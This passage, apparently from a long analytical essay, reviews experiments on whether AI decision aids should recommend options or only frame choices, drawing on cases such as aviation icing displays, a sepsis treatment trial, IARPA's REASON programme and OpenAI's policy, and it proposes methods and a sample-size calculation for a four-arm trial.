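Most of the laboratory experiments tested members of the public, who had no special knowledge of the task and little to lose. Professionals have expertise but often have to decide quickly. Experiments with professionals give mixed support to the fourth premise, that people given only a framing are less likely to follow bad advice and still benefit from good advice. Pilots and clinicians coped better with wrong information when it was presented as a description of the situation than when it was presented as a recommendation. But in a 2026 trial, doctors facing difficult cases of sepsis chose the best treatment most often when an AI system recommended a single option, even though that option was usually not the best one.

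### Displays that describe and displays that command

Cockpit designers distinguish status displays, which describe a situation, from command displays, which tell the pilot how to respond. In 1990 Crocoll and Coury compared the two in a simulated air-defence task and found that wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong status information. A status display still answers a question of fact, and can answer it wrongly, so it is not quite the same as framing a choice. Comparing the two displays therefore tests whether it helps to leave out advice on what to do, but not whether it helps to leave out every verdict.

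The best-known comparison concerns ice on aircraft. Ice on the wings or tail can cause a stall, in which air stops flowing smoothly over the surface and the pilot may lose control. The right response depends on which surface has iced, and pilots can't always see the tail. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, had 27 commercial pilots each fly 20 approaches in a simulator. Eight approaches had ice on the wings, eight had ice on the tail and four had none. Nine pilots had no display, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. The displays were right 70 per cent of the time.

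Pilots did better with either display than without one when its information was accurate, and worse when it was inaccurate. They stalled 18 per cent of the time with accurate information, 30 per cent without a display and 89 per cent with inaccurate information. Those figures combine the two displays, but Sarter and Schroeder report that errors did the most harm with the command display, and when the pilot was unfamiliar with that kind of icing.

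If those rates applied to every icy approach, a display that was right 70 per cent of the time would lead to stalls on about 39 per cent of them (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), which is worse than having no display. It would have to be right about 83 per cent of the time to break even. Withholding the command alone would therefore not have made this system safe, since a status display with the same error rate could also mislead pilots.

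Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be better in high-risk fields, including medicine, unless the system is perfectly reliable. Their result supports the first half of the premise more than the second, because accurate commands also helped. A command also means the pilot doesn't have to work out what to do from a diagnosis, which could matter when a stall is seconds away. The experiment had only nine pilots in each group, so it indicates the direction of these effects more reliably than their size.

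### When automation breaks down

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that compared systems with different degrees of automation. They ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated, then calculated how closely people's performance followed that ranking. A score of +1 means that performance always improved with more automation, −1 that it always worsened, and 0 that there was no relationship.

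| | All experiments with data | Experiments comparing analysis with choosing an action |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | +0.68 |
| Performance after it broke down | −0.34 | −0.90 |

Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The right-hand column covers six experiments in which one system only gathered or analysed information and another also selected an action. This difference is close to the one between framing a choice and recommending an option, and the trade-off appears to be steepest there. But −0.90 seems to come from only two of the six experiments, because the published results of the other four don't include how people performed after a breakdown.

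In these tests the automation stopped and people had to do the task by hand. The result suggests that people who have been choosing for themselves are more prepared to take over. That is a reason to prefer framing if the assistant might become unavailable, but it doesn't show that these people would notice a wrong recommendation.

Most of the participants were students, and the few experiments with professionals do not show the same pattern. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning identified the four experiments that used participants other than students. While the automation worked, more automation was associated with better performance in one experiment (on icing), worse performance in another and no difference in two. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after the automation failed, and it found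 no difference.

The same researchers then had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, with different amounts of automation. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports that more automation improved the crews' awareness of the situation and did not make them worse at handling failures. Defenders of the lumberjack effect reply that the failure was a stuck valve in the plant, while the software that guided the crews kept working. They also suspect that eight crews in each condition were too few to reveal a difference. These objections are fair, so it remains uncertain whether the lumberjack effect applies to experts doing complex work.

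### Instructions and flags in a mental health emergency

The wording of advice can affect decisions even when the information behind it stays the same. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, showed 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, with instructions to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it described him as Muslim or didn't mention religion.

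One group had no AI. The others received advice from a language model, which the researchers had either trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men or left without that bias. Some participants received the advice as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag only if the model had marked the call for risk of violence.

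Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a clear bias. With biased instructions, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. The figures for non-experts were 1.55 and 1.72. If participants called the police for 30 per cent of white men, for example, odds 1.54 times as high would mean calling them for about 40 per cent of African-American men. With biased flags, there was no clear difference by race or religion.

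The next table shows why. It gives the factor by which a suggestion to call the police multiplied participants' odds of calling. A factor of 1 means the suggestion had no effect.

| Advice | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction from the biased model | 2.82 | 3.82 |
| Instruction from the unbiased model | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Flag from the biased model | 0.87 (could be chance) | 0.99 (could be chance) |
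| Flag from the unbiased model | 1.57 | 1.18 (could be chance) |

The flags protected people largely because people didn't act on them. For non-experts, this meant that neither the biased model nor the unbiased one had much influence. Only the clinicians came close to what the fourth premise requires, since they gave some weight to the unbiased flags and none to the biased ones. Adam and colleagues aren't certain why. The biased model may have suggested the police so often that its flags stopped seeming reasonable.

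Participants knew that they should call the police if they expected violence, so a flag also implied a recommendation. The experiment therefore compared two ways of phrasing nearly the same advice. The results suggest that removing an explicit instruction can weaken a system's influence even when people can easily guess what it would recommend. But the experiment did not measure how many decisions were correct overall, so it can't show which phrasing would work better with a model that was usually right.

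### Six difficult cases of sepsis

The most direct test of options against a recommendation among professionals had the opposite result. Doctors treating sepsis must decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, first examined an AI system that recommends a treatment plan. For each patient, the system finds the 100 most similar past cases, groups them by treatment, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. It can choose among 12 plans, which combine four choices about fluid with three about vasopressors.

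The researchers tested the system on 6,928 patients' records that were not used to train it. On a scale that combined survival with changes in how ill the patients were, its recommendations scored 2.97 points better than the original doctors' decisions. They scored 2.98 points worse for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, who are some of the cases where doctors would most want help. That deficit could be due to chance, but the difference between the system's relative performance on these patients and on the rest was too large to be explained that way.

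Between October and December 2025, the researchers then ran an experiment on such cases with 228 US critical care physicians. Each physician made decisions about four to six patients, from a set of six detailed written cases based on real records. They handled one case, chosen at random, without AI. On the others they saw one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider (those with the lowest predicted death rates), or one to three options to avoid (those with the highest).

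Before the experiment, five experienced specialists scored all 14 to 16 treatments available in each case, without seeing the AI's output. A choice counted as optimal if it had the top score, and each case had between one and four optimal treatments.

| Help | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
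| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |

Doctors who saw a recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. They also did better than doctors who saw options to consider, but that difference could be due to chance. No kind of advice led to significantly different results from having no AI. The recommendation came closest to a significant difference, with a 7.7 per cent probability of seeing a difference that large if there were no real effect.

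Even so, the result is a problem for the case for framing. In the laboratory experiments, evidence without a recommendation did best when the AI was right about half the time. This system's recommendation was right less often than that, so by the same pattern doctors should have done better with the options than with the recommendation, but they did not. Going by the last column of the table, the recommendation should also have made doctors' decisions worse, but they did far better than if they had simply followed it.

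### How doctors improved on weak advice

Sivaraman and colleagues attribute this to *advice adaptation*, their term for when a doctor moves towards a recommendation without accepting all of it. The treatments form a grid, with fluid on one axis and vasopressors on the other. If the system recommends less than a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, a doctor who gives the same amount of fluid but adds one vasopressor has chosen an adjacent plan. In the trial, doctors tended to accept the system's plan for fluid and adjust its plan for vasopressors.

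To measure this, the researchers compared doctors who saw a recommendation with doctors who faced the same cases without AI. They also divided the cases by whether the system's advice was good or poor.

| Choice | Without AI | With a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended plan | 8.0% | 26.8% |
| An adjacent plan, when the advice was good | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| An adjacent plan, when the advice was poor | 25.5% | 38.8% |

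Doctors chose adjacent plans less often when the advice was good, presumably because many of them switched to the recommended plan itself, and seem to have chosen them more often when it was poor. On its own, that increase could be due to chance, but the difference between good and poor advice is very clear. When the advice was poor, doctors who chose an adjacent plan were much more likely to make an optimal choice than those who chose something further away.

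However, the doctors may not always have recognised bad advice. The share who adopted the exact recommendation rose by a similar amount whether it was good or poor, which looks like overreliance. Some doctors accepted weak plans, but others improved on them, and these improvements seem to have more than made up for the weak plans that were accepted.

The evidence for adaptation also comes from only six cases. If the best treatment happened to be close to the recommendation in the cases where the advice was poor, a small adjustment would have looked wise. If a system's recommendations were further from the best treatment, adjusting them might not help.

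Doctors who saw the other kinds of advice did not adapt in the same way. When they saw a list of options to consider, the share who chose a listed plan rose from 15.6 to 38.5 per cent, and the researchers found no sign that doctors were more selective when the list was poor. Poor lists of options to avoid put doctors off good treatments, even though such lists left most of the choice open. Doctors who saw one chose a listed plan 4.1 per cent of the time, compared with 15.5 per cent for doctors who had not seen it.

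The doctors' comments offer a possible reason. Seven wrote that the AI made them think harder about the patient or re-examine the case, and five of those seven had seen a recommendation. One doctor who saw options to consider found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence", and 23 who saw options to avoid said they would rather know what to do. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that the lists of options took more effort to interpret and so drew attention away from the patient. These comments fit the results, but they come from a small share of the participants.

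A fuller framing might have avoided some of that frustration. If one treatment calls for more fluid and another for less, it would help the doctor to know what would decide between them, such as whether the patient's heart could cope with the extra fluid. The trial tested lists of treatments without explanations of how they conflicted or what would decide between them, so it is stronger evidence against bare shortlists than against framing in general.

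### Why the results differ

In the sepsis trial, the same model produced the recommendations and the lists of options to consider, so the lists reflected the same mistakes. Following the lists would have led to optimal choices about as rarely as following the recommendations. A shortlist helps people find the right answer only if the model ranks that answer near the top, and in these cases it often did not. The house-price experiment avoided this problem because its evidence covered all three possible answers. When a model performs poorly on a particular kind of case, asking it for more options may produce more poor ones.

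Another difference is whether people could adjust the advice. A person advised to "call the police" can obey or refuse, but can't keep the good part of the advice and change the rest. The doctors could choose from at least 14 treatments, many of which differed from the recommended one in only one respect. Comparing designs only by how often the AI is right treats each recommendation as wholly right or wholly wrong, but a wrong recommendation can still be a useful starting point when a decision has several parts.

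The hospital board's decision is somewhere in between. If an assistant wrongly recommended closing the maternity ward, the board might accept its point about emergencies but convert the ward to a midwife-led unit instead. The board would need to know about such units already, whereas the doctors could see all the alternatives on the screen.

Time pressure affects both designs. The doctors took a median of 106 seconds per case and had no real patient deteriorating in the meantime, whereas the pilots had to respond while flying. Someone in a hurry gains more from a correct instruction, because it saves a step, but has less time to notice that an instruction is wrong or to improve on it. That could explain why errors were so damaging with command displays. But people may also be too rushed to read a framing, so this doesn't settle which design is safer in an emergency.

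Expertise alone can't explain the different results. Clinicians followed instructions to call the police nearly as readily as non-experts did, and were about as susceptible to the biased model. But judging whether a caller might become violent is not the main work of most clinicians, while treating sepsis is routine for critical care physicians. Expertise in the specific decision may matter more than professional status. Wrong information likewise harmed pilots' performance most when they were unfamiliar with the type of icing.

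The sepsis trial may also have been too short for doctors to form bad habits, because each doctor saw the AI's advice on at most five cases. In experiments with laypeople, Zhang (2025, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*) found that overreliance grew with repeated use of an AI and was worst on difficult decisions. Common explanations of the AI's reasoning did not effectively reduce overreliance. Doctors who used the sepsis system every day might start to accept recommendations that they would have adjusted in their first week.

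Information and recommendations may also work better together than apart. *Deciphering automation transparency* varied how much information people received when choosing between uncrewed vehicles. People examined the extra information more closely when they had no recommendation, but the information significantly improved their accuracy only when they had one. This result is more consistent with the sepsis trial than with the fourth premise. Closer attention to the evidence is one benefit supporters of framing hope for, but here it did not lead to better choices.

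### Help first and a recommendation late

Research on pilots suggests a compromise in which an assistant recommends an option only near the end of the decision process. Zhang studied diversions, in which an aircraft has to land somewhere other than its planned destination. The crew might have to consider the weather, remaining fuel, runway lengths and a sick passenger's needs. A conventional system would process all this and recommend an airport. If the recommendation was wrong, the crew would have to work backwards to find out why, when they had little attention to spare.

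Zhang instead proposes supporting the steps that lead up to the decision. While the flight is still normal, for instance, the software might alert the crew that fog is forming at an airport along the route. If a problem then arose, they would already know something about their options. Zhang argues that pilots should be able to use one piece of this help without accepting the rest, because their needs change from moment to moment. Explanations should show how information bears on the pilot's goals, rather than how the AI works internally.

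Under this design, a recommendation can still be useful, but it should come towards the end of the process, when the crew have their own view of the situation to compare it with. A disagreement might reveal something that the crew or the software has overlooked. This would preserve some of the benefit that the sepsis doctors seem to have gained when a recommendation prompted them to think again.

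Sivaraman and colleagues suggest nearly the reverse order, showing the most direct advice first and letting the doctor open further options. They also suggest warning doctors when a case is complex and presenting the advice differently in such cases. Their trial did not test this sequence. Zhang's proposal comes mainly from qualitative studies with pilots, which are better for learning how a tool fits into people's work than for measuring how many good decisions it produces.

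The best time to give a recommendation may depend on whether the person has time to form a view first. A flight crew can follow the weather for hours before they need to divert, so a late recommendation does little harm. A doctor who meets a new patient and must choose a treatment within minutes may not have time to form a view first, so the software would have to recommend a treatment early or not at all.

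## Designing and testing an assistant that gives no verdict

A designer must choose whether the assistant waits for the user's own draft, whether it comments on that draft instead of writing a full list, and when it recommends an option, which could be only if the user asks. A US intelligence programme and OpenAI have each made some of these choices, but neither seems to have published evidence that its design leads to better decisions. Getting that evidence would take a trial with a way to score replies that contain no answer.

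### REASON: comments on an analyst's draft

In 2023, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, invited proposals for a programme called Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online (REASON). The programme aims to build software that comments on an analyst's draft report but does not write the report. The official description, IARPA's *REASON*, compares the software to a grammar checker that looks at evidence and reasoning.

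The REASON programme grew out of a problem with structured analytic techniques. Its manager, Steven Rieber, used to help analysts use them, and the analysts told him the techniques took too long. Intelligence Community News' *Army, IARPA release REASON BAA* reproduces the call for proposals, which includes the same complaint. Under REASON, software would do the work and might apply the more effective techniques automatically. Analysts could ignore any comment they didn't find useful.

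In DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips*, Rieber gives the example of an analyst who finishes a draft and presses a button. The software points to an overlooked document that contains evidence against the draft's main claim, and the analyst lowers the stated confidence.

Software that finds overlooked evidence can't help much when people have seen the evidence and set it aside, as happened in IARPA's own example of what it wants to prevent. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) recalls that nearly all the US intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities came from one source, codenamed Curveball, who had invented it. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) recounts that the only US intelligence official to meet Curveball warned the CIA about his credibility, and a CIA manager replied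 that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said.

REASON also goes beyond framing. IARPA wants it to help analysts determine which explanation has the strongest support, which comes close to a verdict on the facts.

In answers to bidders' questions in spring 2023, IARPA explained how it would test the software. The software's tasks are to find up to eight pieces of relevant evidence that the draft doesn't mention, identify up to eight strengths or weaknesses in the draft's reasoning, and write useful comments. Each phase ends with an exam in which people write reports individually, and raters score the reports for sourcing, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives, logic and accuracy.

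One bidder asked whether the software could also describe evidence missing from the documents that would strengthen or weaken a claim if the analyst found it. IARPA replied that the software could cite only evidence in the documents supplied. The software therefore earns no credit on the evidence test for describing such missing evidence, which is very close to a crux.

There don't seem to be any published results, which may only be because the programme hasn't finished. IARPA planned two phases of 24 and 18 months, so even if work had begun on 8 May 2023, the day proposals were due, it would have continued until November 2026. A good result would show that comments help analysts write better reports. But IARPA has not described any plan to compare these analysts with others who receive the AI's own conclusion, so the exam can't show whether withholding that conclusion is safer.

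Rieber argues that whole reports shouldn't be automated unless the technology is "just about perfect", because mistakes could reach people who make national security decisions. But human analysts make mistakes too, so a fairer standard is whether AI reports would contain fewer serious mistakes than human ones. Rieber also thought, in early 2023, that AI was a long way from matching expert analysts. That is less convincing now that the best models roughly match professional forecasters.

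A better argument is that an analyst can check a comment and discard it. This depends on the comments responding to real flaws, and in 2025 AI reviews of scientific papers often did not. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), researchers planted faulty logic in papers and compared the AI reviews before and after. The faults made no statistically significant difference to the reviews from any of the systems. Newer models may do better, and a developer can easily test this by planting a flaw in a draft and seeing whether the comments change.

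### OpenAI's policy on personal decisions

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon withhold verdicts on "high-stakes personal decisions". If a user asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", for example, ChatGPT should ask questions and weigh the pros and cons with the user rather than give an answer.

Giving no verdict suits questions about relationships because the assistant has heard only one side and the answer depends on what the user wants from the relationship. OpenAI admits in the same announcement that an update earlier that year had made ChatGPT too agreeable. An agreeable assistant that does give a verdict may endorse whatever the user already seems to favour.

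The policy still allows ChatGPT to express a view. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them, but should also give critical feedback when appropriate. For example, ChatGPT may give an opinion on the text message a user plans to send to end a relationship.

The announcement is weak evidence of what ChatGPT does in late 2026. It described a plan, gave no test results, and came before several new generations of models. Anyone can check ChatGPT's current behaviour by asking the question in several wordings and having readers guess which option each reply favours.

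### Whose ideas come first, and how much the assistant adds

It is probably best for users to write brief notes before they see the assistant's framing, but not to choose an option yet. That would help them spot gaps in the assistant's list without giving them a finished plan to defend. This order is a reasonable guess but not an established result, because the experiments that varied the order mostly delayed a recommendation rather than a framing.

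The assistant can then show a full list or comment only on what the user has written. Comments are quicker to read because they leave out what the user already knows, but the user's draft may limit what they cover. If the board's draft discusses only keeping and closing the ward, the assistant could improve every paragraph without mentioning the option of a midwife-led unit. The assistant could avoid this by writing a full framing without showing it, comparing it with the draft, and showing the board only what the draft lacks.

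Designers also have to decide whether the assistant can change the analysis directly. Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GroundWork*, built a system in which the AI can only suggest changes, and a suggestion enters the argument only when a person accepts it. The system divides each argument into parts named by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In the ward example, they might look like this:

| Part | Role | Example |
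|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the argument tries to establish | Closing the ward would make births safer |
| Grounds | Evidence for the claim | The ward has only 300 births a year |
| Warrant | The rule that makes the evidence relevant | Staff who see few emergencies handle them less well |
| Backing | Support for that rule | Studies comparing small and large wards |
| Qualifier | A limit on the claim | Mainly for high-risk births |
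| Rebuttal | A condition under which the claim may fail | Staff could train regularly at the regional hospital |

Separating the parts shows the board where its members disagree. A member might accept that the ward has only 300 births a year but doubt that this makes the staff less skilled. People often leave the warrant unstated, so it is a good place to look for cruxes.

Vink and colleagues tested the system with only four experts, from consulting, product development, law and immunology, and did not measure whether it improved decisions. The experts pointed out that the diagram did not distinguish the role a piece of evidence plays from how much it should count, which depends on such things as its source and age. A framing that presents a rumour and an official inspection in the same way would hide the difference in how much each should count.

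The designer still has to decide whether the assistant should give a verdict late, only on request, or never. Never giving one makes sense when the user's choice depends mainly on their values, or when the model's verdict changes with the wording of the question. In other cases it could withhold good advice, and the sepsis trial suggests that even a flawed recommendation can prompt an expert to reconsider.

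A late verdict preserves some of that benefit. The assistant frames the choice, the user records a tentative decision, and the assistant then recommends an option. Giving a verdict only on request leaves the user in control, but the people who most need correcting may be too confident to ask. People seldom asked in the face-matching experiment. A late verdict therefore seems the better default when the model has a good record on similar questions and the user has time.

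### When withholding a verdict does harm

In an emergency, an assistant should usually tell the user what to do. Someone who smells gas in the kitchen needs to leave, and a list of considerations would only delay them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, is surprisingly cautious here. The October 2025 version tells the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm without being "prescriptive about the solution", and its sample reply to a gas leak suggests that the user "might consider leaving the area immediately".

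That wording is too tentative for a gas leak. OpenAI has a reason to be cautious, since wrong instructions could also injure someone. The reply it rejects tells the user to unplug the stove and perhaps look for a valve in the basement. But an assistant can tell someone to get out without giving them repair instructions. The same document approves a more direct reply to a user frightened by a stranger outside their home. That reply lists steps they "should take immediately", starting with calling the emergency services.

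A verdict is also appropriate when the evidence is lopsided. Suppose someone with severe toothache asks whether to take three times the maximum dose of paracetamol. An assistant would seriously mislead them by presenting pain relief and the risk of fatal liver damage as a trade-off for them to weigh. It should tell them not to take that dose, and then frame the choices that remain, such as other painkillers or an emergency dentist.

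Withholding a verdict can mislead even when each statement in the framing is true. Readers may reasonably assume that an adviser who lists an option thinks it is worth considering. If the assistant finds that it is illegal to run a maternity ward with three posts empty, it should tell the hospital board so directly rather than leave the board to infer this from one item in a long list.

A designer needs a way to decide when the evidence is lopsided enough for the assistant to recommend an option. The assistant could check whether one option stays best under every plausible answer to the cruxes and every reasonable view of what matters. If one does, the assistant should name it and explain why the others fail. If the ranking changes when the board cares a little more about short journeys, the assistant should frame the choice instead.

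An assistant that is allowed to give a verdict when only one option is reasonable may wrongly treat the option it favors as the only reasonable one. FDA's exception for cases with only one clinically appropriate option has the same weakness. Developers can at least monitor the problem by recording how often the assistant gives a verdict and asking outside experts to judge a sample of those cases without seeing the verdict.

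### Scoring a framing without an answer key

A framing can't be checked against an answer key the way a recommendation can, because it gives no answer. Two good framings of the same decision may also differ, and nobody may ever learn which option would have been best. IARPA faced a similar problem before it launched REASON. In its *Methods for Evaluating Analytic Quality of Reasoning RFI* (2021), IARPA asked researchers how to measure whether a report covers the key evidence, evaluates it properly and draws sound inferences. It specified in the full request that the measures should work even if the truth never became known.

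Coverage is the most important measure, because readers are bad at noticing omissions. To measure it, testers need a list of the options and considerations that matter, and their first list will be incomplete. REASON's testers planned to search for evidence themselves, then add anything relevant that the competing systems found. They also promised not to penalise a system for identifying a valid weakness missing from their list.

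Testers can also build a reference list by introducing the gaps themselves. In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), researchers put known defects into cybersecurity reports and graded whether AI comments covered each one clearly, partially or not at all. Testers could similarly delete the midwife-led unit from the board's draft and check whether the assistant restores it.

Testers should also give serious items more weight when they score coverage. Suppose ten considerations matter to the ward decision, and testers give three serious ones a weight of 3 and the other seven a weight of 1, for a total of 16. Assistant A finds one serious item and all seven minor ones, while assistant B finds all three serious items and three minor ones. A scores higher on a simple count, by 80 per cent to 60, but B scores higher once the items are weighted, by 75 per cent (12 ÷ 16) to 63 (10 ÷ 16). The weighted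 score better reflects the harm that each omission could do.

An assistant can raise its coverage by writing a very long list or by repeating one point in different words, so testers should also measure *distinctness*. REASON limits each system to eight items of evidence and discounts repeats. Its score belongs to a family of measures that also reward systems for putting the best items first. A common version is

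score = sum of [value of item ÷ log₂(position + 1)] ÷ the highest possible sum.

Suppose every item has a value of 3, and that value halves each time a point is repeated. A list with three different points scores 3 + 1.89 + 1.5 = 6.39 before the final division. A list that makes the same point three times scores 3 + 0.95 + 0.38 = 4.32, or 68 per cent as much. IARPA did not publish its exact formula in 2023, so the halving is only an illustration.

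*Factual support* is the share of claims that the evidence backs up. Testers should also check the links between facts, because a conclusion can be unsupported even when the facts behind it are true. *ReportLogic* (2026) gives the example of an AI report on laboratory equipment that listed trends such as growth in the biomedical industry and concluded that demand would rise, but rarely explained how those trends would increase demand.

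*ReportLogic* also criticises a report for reading like a checklist that never resolves its trade-off. This is fair for a report that should reach a conclusion, but an assistant that frames a choice leaves the trade-off unresolved on purpose. Testers who borrow a scoring scheme from ordinary reports need to remove criteria like this one, but they should still penalise a framing that lists considerations without showing how they conflict.

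### Testing whether a crux matters

Testers can check directly whether a question is a crux. They could tell some board members to assume that the hospital will fill its vacant posts and others to assume that it won't, then compare their choices. If both groups choose the same option, the question is not a crux for them.

Some cruxes are worth much more than others. Suppose the board gives the two leading options these scores out of 100, depending on whether it can fill the posts:

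| Option | Posts filled | Posts not filled |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the ward | 80 | 20 |
| Convert to a midwife-led unit | 60 | 55 |

If the chance of filling the posts is 60 per cent, keeping the ward has an expected score of 56 (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20) and converting it has 58. The board should convert it, but if it could learn the answer first, it would choose the better option each time and expect 70 (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 55). In general,

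value of an answer = expected score if the board knows it − best expected score if it doesn't.

Knowing the answer here is worth 12 points. If the chance of filling the posts were only 5 per cent, the answer would still determine the choice, but knowing it would be worth just 1 point, because the board could already be almost sure that the posts would not be filled. Testers can use this calculation to check whether an assistant puts the most useful questions first.

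The Forecasting Research Institute uses a related idea in its conditional trees. A tree branches on the possible answers to a question, and forecasters estimate the probability of the final outcome along each branch. A question is informative if those probabilities differ widely and each answer is reasonably likely. But a large change in a probability doesn't always change a decision. If the board would keep the ward whenever it had at least a 50 per cent chance of filling the posts, news that raised the chance from 60 to 90 per cent would not change its choice.

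### How far raters agree

People will have to judge much of this, and they often disagree. In *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), 15 raters scored 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems, using a scoring guide based on the official US standards for analysis. The raters had marked essays before and received two hours of training and practice.

The researchers measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that differences in the scores come entirely from differences between the reports. They then repeated the calculation for averages of several raters. A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown formula, predicts how much averaging should help. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the reliability of an average of *k* raters is

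*kr* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

| Raters averaged | Agreement in the study | Prediction from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | – |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A single rater's score is therefore nearly useless for deciding whether one framing is better than another. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters. By the formula, agreement would reach 0.80 with seven. Removing a criterion about charts and other visual information raised agreement among three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, nearly as much as doubling the number of raters would. Cutting vague or irrelevant criteria may be cheaper than hiring more raters.

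The raters also complained that the guide encouraged box-ticking. Reports earned marks for including a feature, such as a heading that separated evidence from assumptions, even if the feature was poorly executed. An assistant could similarly earn high marks by putting the heading "Cruxes" above questions that don't affect the choice.

The guide's "makes accurate judgments" criterion would penalise a good framing. It gave no points for an unclear judgement, one for a conditional judgement and two for an unconditional one. The statement that the board can't staff the ward safely unless it fills the posts would earn only one point, although that is what a framing should contain. This criterion was also only weakly related to the others.

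Even 15 raters who agree can share the same mistake. In their 2018 paper, Marcoci and colleagues found that training improved agreement among raters and brought their scores closer to those of experts who had helped develop the problems. How the criteria were combined into a total also made a considerable difference. Neither paper tested whether highly rated reports reached more accurate conclusions, and the trials of ACH suggest that they may not.

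Testers can check a scoring method by giving it work with known flaws. *DREAM* (2026) generated two fluent versions of a report on each of ten questions, one of which contained errors such as circular arguments. The measure being tested scored the flawed versions about 40 per cent lower. A method that scored both versions alike would be measuring the writing rather than the reasoning. To rank two assistants, testers should also compare framings in pairs, because HypoArena's rubric scores were too close together to separate the models.

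### Measuring what the person does

A good framing is useful only if it helps someone decide, so a trial also has to measure people's decisions. For questions with known answers, the main measure is the share that people get right. Choices that depend on values can't be scored this way, but researchers can show people the complete reference list afterwards and ask whether they would still make the same choice. If many would change their minds, the assistant left out something they cared about.

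Overreliance and underreliance are harder to measure when people see no recommendation. Testers can record what the assistant would have recommended and count how often people choose it anyway. Suppose the hidden recommendation is wrong, and 30 per cent of people with no AI choose that option, compared with 45 per cent of those who see the framing. The framing has led an extra 15 people in 100 to the wrong option. Comparing the same two groups when the hidden recommendation is right shows how much the framing steers people towards the right option.

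Researchers should also calculate the evidence threshold, which can't be inferred from accuracy alone. They should record how long people take to decide, because a slightly better decision may not be worth an extra hour.

The last measure is whether people notice an option that researchers have deliberately left out. Suppose 40 per cent of people without AI think of the midwife-led unit themselves, but only 20 per cent of those who read a framing that omits it do. The incomplete framing would then have stopped some people from thinking of it. Researchers should record whether people mention the unit unprompted before asking whether anything is missing, because asking leads people to look for a gap.

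### A trial with four arms

A suitable trial would randomly assign people to one of four groups, or arms:

1. **Unaided.** They see the case and decide.
2. **Framing only.** They also see the options, considerations, tensions and cruxes.
3. **Recommendation only.** They see the case, one recommended option and a short reason for it.
4. **Framing, then recommendation.** They read the framing, record a tentative choice, see the recommendation and make a final choice.

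Researchers would prepare about 40 cases, such as past decisions with known outcomes or cases where a panel of specialists agrees on the best option. They would choose the cases so that the assistant's recommendation is right in half and wrong in half. The framing and the recommendation must come from the same analysis, so that both contain any factual mistakes the model made. Otherwise the trial would compare a good analysis with a bad one.

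Each participant would decide eight cases, four of each kind, without knowing which kind each case was. They would then decide two cases that depend on values. In one of these, the assistant's output would leave out an important option, and the short reason in the recommendation arm would leave out the same one. This would test whether omissions are easier to notice in a framing than in a recommendation, which the fault-tree experiments could not show.

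In the fourth arm, the final choices show whether a late recommendation adds anything, and the tentative choices show whether people think less carefully when they know a recommendation is coming. If their tentative choices are worse than those of people who see only a framing, expecting a recommendation has done some harm.

A rough sample size comes from the standard formula for comparing two percentages. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each arm needs

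*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

decisions. If people decide correctly 60 per cent of the time in one arm and 70 per cent in another, this is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 353. The trial needs that many for cases where the assistant is right and as many again for cases where it is wrong, because framing may help in one and hurt in the other.

Several decisions by one person provide less information than the same number by different people, because some people are better at the task than others. Researchers adjust for this by multiplying *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of decisions of each kind per person and *ρ* is how similar one person's results are. If *m* is 4 and *ρ* is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.3, and each arm needs about 459 decisions of each kind, or 115 people.

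| Design | People per arm | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One decision per person | 706 | 2,824 |
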